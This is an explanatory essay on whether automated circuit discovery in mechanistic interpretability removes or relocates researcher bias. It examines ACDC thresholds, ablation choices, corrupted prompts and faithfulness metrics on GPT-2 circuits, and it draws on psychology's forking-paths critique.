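# Does automating interpretability remove researcher bias or relocate it?

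## What is automated, and what researcher bias would mean here

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains a neural network's behavior in terms of its internal computations. In the field's early years, researchers worked slowly by hand, altering one part of a network after another and observing how the output changed to work out which parts did what. Algorithms now do much of the search for the relevant parts, and agents built on language models have begun to write the explanations.

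The usual argument for automation is that large models are too big for people to analyse by hand. Automation also appeals because it seems more objective. A researcher who has spent months on a hypothesis may start to see it everywhere, whereas a program applies the same rule to every connection. But people still write the rule, choose the examples and set the cut-off, and the same bias could enter through those decisions, where fewer people look for it.

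Interpretability research already has a case of results that depended on method. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right and that their experimental methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

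### One prompt and its circuit

The field's standard example is the task of completing the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, usually answers "Mary", as a human reader would. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to find which parts of the model produce that answer. They named the task indirect object identification because "Mary" is the sentence's indirect object.

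Researchers must choose how to measure a model's performance before they can look for the mechanism behind it. Wang and colleagues relied mainly on the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. But it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, because other words were also possible in that position. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) defines success as predicting the right next word, and reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the task.

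GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads, which move information between word positions, and one MLP, which processes each position separately. Each head and MLP reads from a shared running sum and adds its output to it. In a computational graph of the model, every component is a node, and an edge runs from it to each later component that can read its output. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, counting the edges into each attention head's three inputs separately.

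A circuit is a small part of this graph that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Their explanation relies mainly on three of these groups: duplicate token heads, which detect that "John" has occurred twice; S-inhibition heads, which steer later heads away from "John"; and name mover heads, which copy the remaining name to the output.

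The evidence for such a claim comes from activation patching, which needs two prompts. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour. The corrupted prompt matches it but lacks the relevant information. Wang and colleagues made theirs by swapping in three unrelated names, along the lines of "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The grammar survives, but no name is now the right answer. The experiment then goes like this:

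1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, but overwrite one component's value with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the logit difference falls. A large fall suggests that the component carries information the task needs.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this denoising, which tests what restores the behaviour, and calls the reverse noising, which tests what breaks it. The two tests can disagree when a network has backup components, because noising can then make an important component look dispensable. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because backup heads took over.

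The choice of corrupted prompt also matters. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) gives an example that pairs "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in", which removes "Paris" as the answer and introduces a rival, "Rome". Corrupting a prompt with three random names introduces no rival answer. Both methods are sensible, but they measure slightly different things.

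Ablation switches a component off by overwriting its value, commonly with one of three replacements. Zero ablation writes in zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components depend on the usual average value. Mean ablation writes in that average, which keeps what is constant across prompts, such as the fact that a name is present, and erases what varies, such as which name it is. Resample ablation writes in the component's value on some other input, as in the patching experiment above. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer resampling and cite the argument that zeros and averages push a model into states it would never reach in ordinary use.

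Researchers usually score a finished circuit on faithfulness, which they measure by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking how much of the behaviour remains. For the 26-head circuit, the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer, came within 0.1. Wang and colleagues still preferred the larger one, because it was much easier to show, with further knockouts, that the smaller one was incomplete. More than one circuit can therefore score well on faithfulness, and the score also depends on how the researcher ablates. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) breaks the procedure into six separate choices, including the replacement value and the word positions to overwrite. No two of the well-known studies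 it compares made all six choices the same way.

### Which stages run without a person

Conmy and colleagues derived a workflow from the manual circuit studies of the time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same pipeline in five stages.

| Stage | What Wang and colleagues did | Who or what does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a behaviour, prompts and a metric | Wrote 15 sentence templates, filled them with random names, chose the logit difference | A researcher, almost always |
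| Choose the units | Took attention heads at given word positions and left the MLPs alone | A researcher, sometimes with units that a sparse autoencoder has learned from the model's activity |
| Search for the circuit | Patched heads one by one, working backwards from the output | An algorithm such as ACDC |
| Explain the parts | Studied attention patterns and designed an experiment for each group of heads | A researcher or a language-model agent |
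| Evaluate | Tested faithfulness, completeness and minimality | A formula that a researcher picked, sometimes a second language model as judge |

ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, automates only the search for a circuit's components; they left explaining the components to later work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built to explain components. A researcher gives it the task, 20 prompts and the list of components in the circuit. For each component, the agent proposes a few hypotheses, designs experiments and reads the results, repeating these steps until it settles on a description.

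In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes a more ambitious agent that would turn a doctor's objection to a diagnosis into a hypothesis about the model's internals, find the components at fault, choose a tool to correct them and verify the repair. Barez presents this as a research agenda, and no finished version exists.

The top row of the table has changed least. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, a circuit is always defined relative to some task, and so far people have defined the tasks. They also acknowledge that researchers who explain models by hand follow their intuition through several rounds of guessing and testing. The published paper rarely shows more than the final round. Automated methods may seem opaque, but the fair comparison is with this practice rather than with an ideal of open manual work.

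### Bias without cheating

Psychology confronted this problem earlier. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions analysts make in collecting and analysing data: when to stop collecting, which observations to drop, which conditions to compare, which variables to control for. Usually several answers are defensible. For example, the paper found that in about 30 articles from one journal, researchers who discarded "too fast" reaction times had used cut-offs of 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, among others, none of which is wrong.

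Simmons and colleagues then simulated how often a researcher with such freedom would find an effect when none exists. A standard test should give this kind of false alarm 5% of the time. The simulated researcher could choose between two outcome measures, add ten observations per group if the first result was not significant, control for gender, or leave out one of three conditions. Any one of these options raised the false-alarm rate to between 7.7% and 12.6%, and all four together raised it to 61%. They also ran a real experiment and used the same sort of freedom to get the impossible result that hearing a Beatles song made students almost a year and a half younger.

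None of this requires dishonesty, only an ambiguous decision and a person who wants a particular result. Simmons and colleagues wrote that the behaviour is "not the by-product of malicious intent".

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, went further and argued that the problem arises even when a researcher runs a single analysis. Write *y* for the data, φ for the analyst's choices and *T* for the resulting test. If the analyst fixes φ in advance, the test is *T*(*y*; φ) and its stated error rate is correct. Trying many versions and reporting the best is fishing, which is widely known to be wrong. Gelman and Loken thought most researchers instead run one test but settle its details after seeing the data, which they wrote as *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)). Different data would have led to a different and equally reasonable test. They imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans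 do better at arithmetic when the problems concern health care or the military. An effect only in men would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only in women, since women might be more sensitive to context. The analyst honestly reports running one test, but the other tests that different data would have prompted still inflate the chance of finding something.

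Wang and colleagues' switch from zero to mean ablation fits this pattern. They tried zero ablation, got noisy results, gave a sound reason for the noise, and used averages instead. They told their readers about the change, but they might well have kept zero ablation if it had given a clean picture.

The analogy with psychology is limited because circuit studies seldom rely on a significance test, so they have no 5% false-positive rate to inflate. Researchers are instead tempted by a high faithfulness score, a graph small enough to draw, or a head that does what they guessed. Gelman and Loken add that forking paths do little harm where effects are large and measurements precise. Researchers can measure whether circuit discovery meets those conditions.

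### Instability, directional bias and inherited defaults

Critics of interpretability often use "bias" for any sign that a result depends on the analyst. This conflates three conditions that need different evidence.

Instability means that a result changes, in no particular direction, when the data, settings or random seed change. Mahale ran one circuit-finding library on the indirect-object task under 15,840 combinations of settings, all from published code. Fewer than half (7,561) returned a circuit. The median pair of these circuits had a Jaccard index of 4%, meaning that the edges they shared made up 4% of all the edges found in either. The most common summary of the results placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers. Differences in circuit size explain part of this disagreement, but 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers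 when size was held fixed. This is substantial instability, though for only one model and one task. It is not evidence of bias, because Mahale ran every combination in the grid and nobody favoured a particular answer.

Directional bias is a shift towards what the analyst expects or wants. Haklay and colleagues found signs that the language model inside their agent had memorised the published findings on at least one test task. An agent that remembers the accepted answer may favour it regardless of its own experimental results, but memorisation alone does not prove that this happened. A direct test has to vary the expectation and hold everything else constant. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) did this in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* by giving AI analysts opposing beliefs about the same data.

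An inherited default is a choice that a tool's author made and that every later user receives with the tool. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measures how much circuits vary, but even this study ran a standard library on its default settings except where the researchers chose to vary one. Its indirect-object prompts came from the generator that Wang and colleagues had written years before. This is normal practice and makes studies comparable, but it also allows ten studies to agree because they share a setting. A default can therefore hide instability as well as spread a bias.

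Instability and directional bias are still connected, because the more a result varies across defensible settings, the more an analyst can steer it toward a preferred answer, knowingly or not.

### Removal or relocation

The case that automation removes bias starts from consistency. A search algorithm applies the same cut-off to every edge, whether or not the edge fits the researcher's expectations. Anyone with the code, prompts and settings can rerun the search, which nobody can do with a colleague's intuition. Even an arbitrary setting is written in a file, where a critic can change it. Mahale's grid also supports this side, because no team could repeat a manual circuit analysis thousands of times to find out how much its own choices mattered.

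The case for relocation is that a rule has to have inputs. Méloux and colleagues write the finished circuit as

*C* = 𝒜({*Ŝ*(*e*)}, Λ)

where *Ŝ*(*e*) is the estimated importance of each component or edge *e*, averaged over a set of prompts, Λ stands for settings such as the threshold, and 𝒜 is the procedure that turns scores into a circuit. The model enters this formula only through the scores, and the scores depend on which clean prompts somebody collected and how somebody corrupted them. Méloux and colleagues conclude that a circuit is "a compound effect of the estimation pipeline" and not a product of the model alone. On this view automation can make matters worse, because a reader who sees the name of an algorithm may take its output for a plain fact about the network and never ask who set Λ.

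Automation could remove researcher bias at one stage of a study and relocate it at another. The case for removal gains support if results hold steady across defensible inputs, or if people with different expectations run the tool separately and get the same answer. The case for relocation gains support if results change substantially with inputs that somebody had to choose, and more so if papers don't report those inputs. To support the stronger claim that bias in particular has moved into the settings, those changes must also favour what someone expected.

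Four questions sort this out for any given method:

1. Which choices did the automation take over from the researcher?
2. Which choices did it leave in place, and which new ones did it add?
3. How far do those choices move the result?
4. Does anything show them moving it towards what someone expected or wanted?

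## ACDC: automating the search for a circuit

Automated circuit discovery in language models largely began with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues released in 2023. Newer methods have since overtaken it. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced the first of these, edge attribution patching (EAP). ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tests, whereas EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of all edges at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass. On two of three tasks, EAP also came closer than ACDC to the circuits researchers had found by hand.

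On *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, a refinement called EAP-IG did best on average. ACDC does not appear in the results. Another family of methods trains a mask over all the edges at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that one of these, Edge Pruning, finds circuits in GPT-2 that are as faithful as ACDC's with less than half the edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the MIB benchmark in which entries that combined the scores of several methods matched or beat the strongest single methods.

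ACDC is still the clearest case to study because a reader can follow its rule by hand and because Conmy and colleagues tested many of their own choices.

### One edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues divide manual circuit research into three steps. ACDC automates only the third, the patching experiments that remove whatever the behaviour does not depend on. A person still chooses the task, the metric and the units beforehand. A person also decides when to stop, because researchers repeat the whole cycle with slightly different prompts or units "until they are satisfied" with the explanation. Someone who dislikes a circuit can still change the prompts and run the search again.

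To run ACDC, a researcher supplies clean prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a threshold τ. The algorithm measures damage with the KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D_KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*w*) log [*P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*)]

Here *P*(*w*) is the probability that the full model gives to each possible next word *w*, and *Q*(*w*) is the probability that the pruned network gives it. The result is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as they diverge. ACDC averages it over all the prompts and proceeds as follows:

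1. Start with the full graph, at the output node.
2. Take one edge into that node and overwrite the value it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the network and measure the KL divergence from the full model.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Do the same for every other edge into the node, then move to the next node back towards the input.

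Write *G* for the full model, *H* for the circuit as it stands, and *H*′ for the same circuit without the edge under test. ACDC removes the edge when

D_KL(*G*‖*H*′) − D_KL(*G*‖*H*) < τ

Under this rule, the circuit ACDC finds in a given network can depend on the order in which it tests the edges. Suppose, as an invented example, that edges A and B do the same job, so that each backs up the other. Removing either one alone raises the divergence by 0.01, removing both raises it by 0.30, and τ is 0.05. If ACDC tests A first, it measures a rise of 0.01 and drops A. Removing B as well would then raise the divergence by another 0.29, so it keeps B. If it tests B first, it drops B and keeps A.

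Now add an edge C, whose removal raises the divergence by 0.06 whatever has happened to A and B. ACDC keeps C at τ = 0.05 and drops it at τ = 0.07, and a researcher could defend either value. That makes four possible circuits:

| | A tested first | B tested first |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.05 | B and C | A and C |
| τ = 0.07 | B | A |

The circuit at the top left and the one at the bottom right have no edge in common.

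The threshold also limits the damage from each removal but not the total. If removing each of twenty edges adds 0.01 to the divergence, ACDC will remove all twenty at τ = 0.05 and finish with a divergence of 0.20. Small losses add up in practice. On the "docstring" task, which involves completing the documentation of a Python function, a run with τ = 0.095 ended with a divergence of 1.2.

Some recent descriptions of ACDC give a different rule. In the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) and the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026), ACDC compares the pruned network with the full model at every step, so the total loss has to stay within the limit. Under that rule, ACDC would drop only four of the twenty edges. Two teams could use the same name and the same τ and get quite different circuits, though readers can at least spot the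 difference because both rules are written down.

### What ACDC recovered

ACDC's best-known success is on a task called Greater-Than. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small tends to complete the year with a number above 17. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already worked out by hand which parts of the model do this. ACDC selected 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit they had found, and together they covered all five of its component types.

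This result is far better than chance. The hand-found circuit has 262 edges as Conmy and colleagues coded it, so 68 edges drawn at random from the model would include fewer than one of them on average. But by the same count, ACDC returned only about a quarter of the circuit.

On the indirect-object task, a run with τ = 0.0575 returned nine attention heads, which were enough to do the task. All nine were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. The run used 50 prompts from a single template and took eight minutes on one graphics processor.

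ACDC also did more than confirm what human analysts already believed. Heimersheim and Janiak had explained the docstring task, in a small four-layer model, with a circuit of eight heads. ACDC's circuit included another head, which they had left out at first and later added to improve performance, and it showed for the first time where that head connects to the rest.

### How far the settings move the result

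Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC over a wide range of thresholds. At each threshold, they counted how many edges of the hand-found circuit ACDC returned and how many other edges it included. They summarised the results as the area under the resulting curve (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for random guessing. They repeated this with a different metric and with a different replacement value for the removed edges.

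| Task | KL divergence, corrupted prompts | Task's own metric, corrupted prompts | KL divergence, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |

On the indirect-object task, changing only the metric or only the replacement value can take ACDC from a good score to a poor one. Scores on the docstring task hardly change. Zeros look worse than corrupted inputs in all three rows, but on two toy transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros and did badly with corrupted inputs. No setting is best everywhere, and Conmy and colleagues declined to draw general conclusions about the best method.

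The Greater-Than result looks less typical beside this table. The run that found the 68 edges used the task's own metric, the gap in probability between years that fit and years that don't, instead of the KL divergence that the paper recommends. It set τ = 0.01585. Over the full range of thresholds, the task's metric scored only 0.461. Conmy and colleagues disclose both the settings and the sweep in their appendices, and neither shows that they searched for a flattering run. But someone who read only the abstract would probably expect the method to do this well in general.

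Conmy and colleagues had sound reasons to prefer KL divergence. A circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's. On the indirect-object task, some circuits scored above 15 while the full model scores around 4, so they did the task "better" than the model they were supposed to explain. The team also tried setting ACDC to match the model's logit difference instead of maximising it, but found the search unstable.

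The threshold τ strongly affects the circuit's size. For the docstring task, ACDC returned 34 edges at τ = 0.095 and 258 at τ = 0.005. The threshold also affects which kinds of component appear. The circuit of Wang and colleagues includes "negative" heads, which push down the score of the right name. If the metric is logit difference, removing one of these heads improves the metric, so ACDC drops it at any threshold. KL divergence counts any change in the output as damage, so ACDC can in principle keep these heads, but it recovered them only at very small thresholds. One such run used τ = 0.00398, about a fourteenth of the value that gave the nine-head circuit. It returned 443 edges and included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

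A researcher's preferences could affect the result unnoticed through the choice of threshold. Someone who wants a graph small enough to print will choose a high threshold, and the explanation will then leave out the components that work against the behaviour.

The visiting order has a smaller effect. ACDC normally works from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads to lower, although that numbering is arbitrary. On one task, which tests whether a two-layer model can continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, Conmy and colleagues got better results by visiting lower-numbered heads first, so they adopted that order. In Gelman and Loken's terms, this is a forking path because the choice depended on the data, although the paper reports it openly.

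Conmy and colleagues also built a toy transformer with two heads that back each other up, like A and B above. ACDC dropped the head it tested first and kept the other. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, measured how much such backups matter in GPT-2 small. They extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds, first with ordinary patching and then with a combination of noising and denoising meant to keep both backups. For indirect-object circuits of 1,000 edges, pairs of ordinary ACDC circuits differed by about 22 more edges than pairs from the combined method. Backups therefore make the circuits less stable, but only slightly at that size. Backups also tend to connect components with the same function, so a circuit that lists only one of them may still describe the computation correctly while understating how many parts can carry it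 out.

Later methods remove some of these choices and add others. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a search that passes over the components repeatedly until no more can be removed, but someone still has to choose the order of the first pass. EAP scores each edge separately, so it has no visiting order, but its user has to decide how many of the top-scoring edges to keep. EAP also cannot use KL divergence, the metric that Conmy and colleagues found most reliable, because the divergence is at its minimum in the unaltered model and its gradient there is zero. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates correlated only weakly with the effects they were supposed to approximate (*R*² = 0.27).

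Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids the cut-off by giving every edge a continuous importance score instead of deciding which edges are in or out. Mueller and colleagues keep the cut-off but score each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, so that a method can't win the comparison through a lucky choice of threshold.

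The sweeps are also the best argument for automation. Because ACDC's rule is explicit, rerunning it at another τ takes only minutes or hours of computing time. This let Conmy and colleagues show that whether the negative heads appear in the circuit depends on the threshold. Manual studies may well have the same dependence, but nobody could plot it.

### Human circuits as the answer key

Every score in the AUC table treats a circuit that people found as the right answer, so the test is partly circular. If those people were wrong about part of the network, an algorithm scores higher by repeating their mistake than by avoiding it. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the human-found circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss more important ones. Syed and colleagues, who used the same kind of test to show that EAP beats ACDC, call these circuits "imperfect" and point out that the test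 can't be used on tasks nobody has yet explained. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG, warns that these circuits "may be unreliable".

The answer key also reflects choices by the people testing the algorithm. Wang and colleagues described groups of heads and the links between groups. To get a list of edges, Conmy and colleagues joined every head in one group to every head in the groups it was linked to, which gave 1,041 edges. For Greater-Than, they left out many of the connections into the middle layers because these would have made up more than half of the circuit. Both decisions are sensible, but different decisions would have changed every score.

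The docstring task shows how misleading such a key can be. Heimersheim and Janiak had suggested which edges mattered but lacked the software to test them. When Conmy and colleagues ran that circuit alone, it scored the wrong variable name above the right one, with an average logit difference of −1.6, against 0.48 for the full model. The ACDC circuit that most resembled it did about as badly, at −1.7. The larger ACDC circuit, with 258 edges, came much closer to the full model, at 0.58. But the human circuit has only 37 edges, so at least 221 of those 258 would count as errors against it.

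In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the human circuits on new prompts. They counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model when everything outside the circuit was replaced. The indirect-object circuit agreed 99% of the time and the docstring circuit only 34%. ACDC circuits of the same size averaged 95% and 36%. The human circuit is a demanding standard for the indirect-object task but a poor one for the docstring task, so a high AUC means something different on each.

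Circular scoring can also bias a method in a particular direction. One reason Conmy and colleagues give for recommending KL divergence is that it recovers several circuits researchers had already found. Anyone who runs ACDC with that default therefore uses a setting chosen partly for its agreement with earlier human work. This is the closest thing to directional bias in the ACDC paper, but the evidence is indirect. KL divergence had other advantages, such as needing no list of right and wrong answers, and Conmy and colleagues might well have chosen it anyway.

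Some tests don't need a human-made circuit for comparison. Conmy and colleagues made "reset networks" by shuffling some of a trained model's weights, which destroys its abilities but roughly preserves general statistics such as the typical size of its internal values. If a method still finds a circuit for the behaviour in a reset network, that circuit isn't real. ACDC and two rival methods all came much closer to the original model's output when searching the trained network than when searching the reset one. The two rivals still made some progress on the reset network, mostly when they replaced values with zeros, and Conmy and colleagues concluded that these methods were somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist. The result is good evidence that ACDC responds to something real in the trained network, but it can't show which of two different circuits from that network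 is right.

Mueller and colleagues instead trained a model to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task, which gives a correct circuit to compare against, though for an artificial network. The remaining option is to judge circuits by faithfulness alone. Geng and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of equally large ACDC circuits for the same task. In 20.6% of pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score, based on KL divergence, reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts. The difference was usually small, averaging 0.87 percentage points of agreement.

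## Corrupted inputs and replacement values: re-scoring known circuits

Judging circuits by faithfulness alone avoids the need for a human answer key, but a researcher still has to choose the values that replace everything outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tests how much that choice matters by re-scoring other researchers' published circuits, unchanged, with different ablations. Later studies have used newer algorithms and many more circuits, but this one isolates the problem well because only the test changes.

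### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation experiment by six choices:

1. Granularity: the smallest unit can be a layer, an attention head, a single neuron or a learned feature.
2. Component: the researcher can overwrite a node's output, which every later component reads, or a single edge, which only one later component reads, or a whole path from input to output.
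3. Replacement value: zeros, an average, the value from another prompt, or the value that results from adding random noise to the input.
4. Word positions: everywhere in the sentence, or only at particular words.
5. Direction: damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one.
6. Set: overwrite the circuit itself, or everything outside it.

The metric is another choice. No two of the seven published studies in the comparison made all six choices the same way. Hanna, Liu and Variengien's study of Greater-Than and Nanda and colleagues' study of how a model recalls an athlete's sport made five of the six the same way, but the Greater-Than study overwrote values at every word position and the sports study only at some.

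Direction and set combine into four different tests:

| The run starts from | The researcher overwrites | If the circuit is right, the model should |
|---|---|---|
| The clean prompt | The circuit, with corrupted values | Lose the behaviour |
| The corrupted prompt | The circuit, with clean values | Regain the behaviour |
| The clean prompt | Everything else, with corrupted values | Keep the behaviour |
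| The corrupted prompt | Everything else, with clean values | Still lack the behaviour |

Researchers have reported results from both middle rows as "faithfulness". In the second row, clean values that the researcher writes into the circuit can travel through connections outside it, so parts the circuit leaves out may help it pass the test. The third row is stricter, at least when the researcher overwrites edges, because information about the clean prompt can then reach the output only through the circuit.

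### What moves the 87%

To get their 87% for the indirect-object circuit, Wang and colleagues overwrote whole attention heads, at particular word positions, with averages over prompts that contained three unrelated names. They used about seven such prompts for each sentence template. Miller and colleagues varied these details:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Overwrite edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own word positions |
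| Use values from single prompts instead of averages | Lower, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant |
| Overwrite at every word position | Lower |
| Average over more prompts | Steadily higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

A score over 100% counts against the circuit because it overshoots the model the circuit is supposed to copy. The change from heads to edges matters most here because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as heads joined by particular links. Overwriting only the heads outside the circuit keeps every link among the heads inside it, including links that are not part of the explanation, so the 87% is the score of a somewhat larger circuit than the one they described.

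The averaging set probably affects the result because an average over a handful of prompts still carries traces of the names in those prompts, and these can push the model towards a particular wrong answer. With more prompts, the traces average out.

The order of averaging needs some arithmetic. Write *d*_M(*x*) for the full model's logit difference on prompt *x*, and *d*_F(*x*) for the logit difference when only the circuit is intact. Wang and colleagues averaged first and divided afterwards:

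100 × mean[*d*_F(*x*)] / mean[*d*_M(*x*)]

The alternative is to divide first and average afterwards:

100 × mean[*d*_F(*x*) / *d*_M(*x*)]

Here is an invented example with two prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit alone | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| Prompt 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 120% |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.6 | 87% by the first formula, 100% by the second |

The circuit misses on both prompts, yet the second formula gives it a perfect score because the misses cancel. That formula can also give extreme scores when the full model barely prefers either name. If *d*_M is 0.01 and *d*_F is 1, the prompt contributes 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The first formula avoids this by giving more weight to prompts where the model has a strong preference, but it can hide misses too. Even without the extremes,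 scores varied widely from prompt to prompt. When John was the repeated name, they were consistently higher for sentences that begin "When John and Mary" than for those that begin "When Mary and John".

Wang and colleagues' choices did not all move the score in the same direction. Using averages and particular word positions raised it, while the small averaging set and the order of averaging lowered it. Overwriting heads instead of edges kept it under 100%, which looks better than an overshoot. Miller and colleagues present no evidence that the team tried the alternatives and discarded them, but the score was unstable enough that someone who preferred a particular result could have taken advantage of it. Miller and colleagues add that a score above 100% or below zero might have led Wang and colleagues to include different edges, so the choice of test could have changed the circuit as well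 as its score.

The docstring circuit's score also varies with the test. Heimersheim and Janiak had tested the circuit by overwriting whole heads with values from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues overwrote edges instead, the circuit scored much higher with averages as the replacement values than with values from single prompts. Its score also fell sharply when they kept it intact only at the word positions given in its description. They took this as a sign that much of the circuit's computation happens at other positions, which the original test could not have revealed.

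### One edge in X-Proportion

It is easier to see why the ablation changes the answer in models whose programs are known. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know what each part is for. Tracr produced the two toy transformers on which ACDC did better with zeros than with corrupted inputs, and Miller and colleagues found the reason for the difference.

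One of the models, X-Proportion, reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are *x*. For the string y, x, z, x, w it gives 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4. It has only four working parts: the input, one MLP, one attention head and the output. The head gets information about which letters are *x* from the MLP. It also reads directly from the input, but there it uses only the position codes, which mark each letter's place in the string.

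A researcher might test whether the edge from the input to the head belongs in the circuit, using z, w, w, y, x as the corrupted string.

- Under resampling, the researcher replaces the edge's value with its value on the corrupted string. The letters differ, but the position codes are the same in both strings, and the head uses nothing else from this edge. The output stays exactly as it was, so the edge doesn't belong.
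- Under zero ablation, the researcher erases the position codes along with everything else. The head loses the information about which letters came earlier, and the output goes wrong. The edge belongs.

The edge from the MLP to the head belongs in the circuit under both methods. If the edge carried the value from the corrupted string, the model would output the answers for that string, which are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2.

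Conmy and colleagues had used the zero-ablation circuit, including the position edge, as the answer key for algorithms that used resampling. ACDC was therefore penalized for leaving out an edge that had no effect under resampling. When Miller and colleagues used the answer key for resampling instead, ACDC scored perfectly on both models. Two rival algorithms also scored perfectly, one that learns a mask by gradient descent and one that estimates the importance of heads from gradients. Those two needed a second correction, because they had scored whole nodes while the answer key listed edges.

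This could happen in any network with a part whose output is the same on every prompt. Niels and Iván give a toy case in which one node does the whole task and two others always output −1 and +1, which cancel. Zeroing only one of the constant nodes ruins the output, while resampling either changes nothing because its value never varies. A circuit that contains the working node and only one constant node therefore fails completely when the missing node is set to zero, but passes when that node is resampled.

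### The corrupted input as part of the question

Miller and colleagues write that "the ablation partly determines the task." In X-Proportion, which circuit is correct depends on whether the task includes working out the positions. If it does, the circuit for zero ablation is correct, but if the positions are given, the circuit for resample ablation is.

They apply the same argument to the indirect-object task. If the replacement values are zeros, the circuit has to include whatever makes GPT-2 small predict a name. If the replacement values are averages over prompts that all end where a name should come next, they already contain the information that the next word is a name, and the circuit only has to determine which name. "Mean ablation" is therefore an incomplete description unless it specifies which prompts are averaged. An average over ordinary web text would not contain the information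 that a name comes next.

So some of the apparent sensitivity comes from asking two different questions, each with its own correct answer. This argument applies to the replacement value and often to the word positions, but not to everything in the table for the 87%. A small averaging set gives a noisier estimate of the same quantity as a large one. The two orders of averaging are two ways to summarise the same experiment. And Miller and colleagues say there is usually a right choice between edges and heads, because a circuit described as a set of edges needs a test on edges.

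A user of an automated method who picks "zero" or "mean" ablation from a list of settings is also choosing which question to ask. An algorithm can't make that choice from the prompts alone. Choosing a question isn't biased, but readers can easily mistake the answer to a narrow question for the answer to a broad one if the paper names the ablation only in an appendix.

Zhang and Nanda had already shown in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the heads patching finds can depend on which words are corrupted. In the sentence about John and Mary, they first changed the second "John" to "Mary", which kept both original names in place but changed which one repeats. Patching clean values back in then picked out three of the four S-inhibition heads, which steer the model away from the repeated name, and only one of the three name movers, which copy a name to the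 output. When they instead left the second "John" alone and changed the two names at the start of the sentence, patching with logit difference as the metric found all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads. Both results are correct, but each shows only part of the circuit. A researcher who had run only one of these experiments could have described the mechanism quite differently, so Zhang and Nanda advise corrupting different words in turn.

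### Noise against replacement

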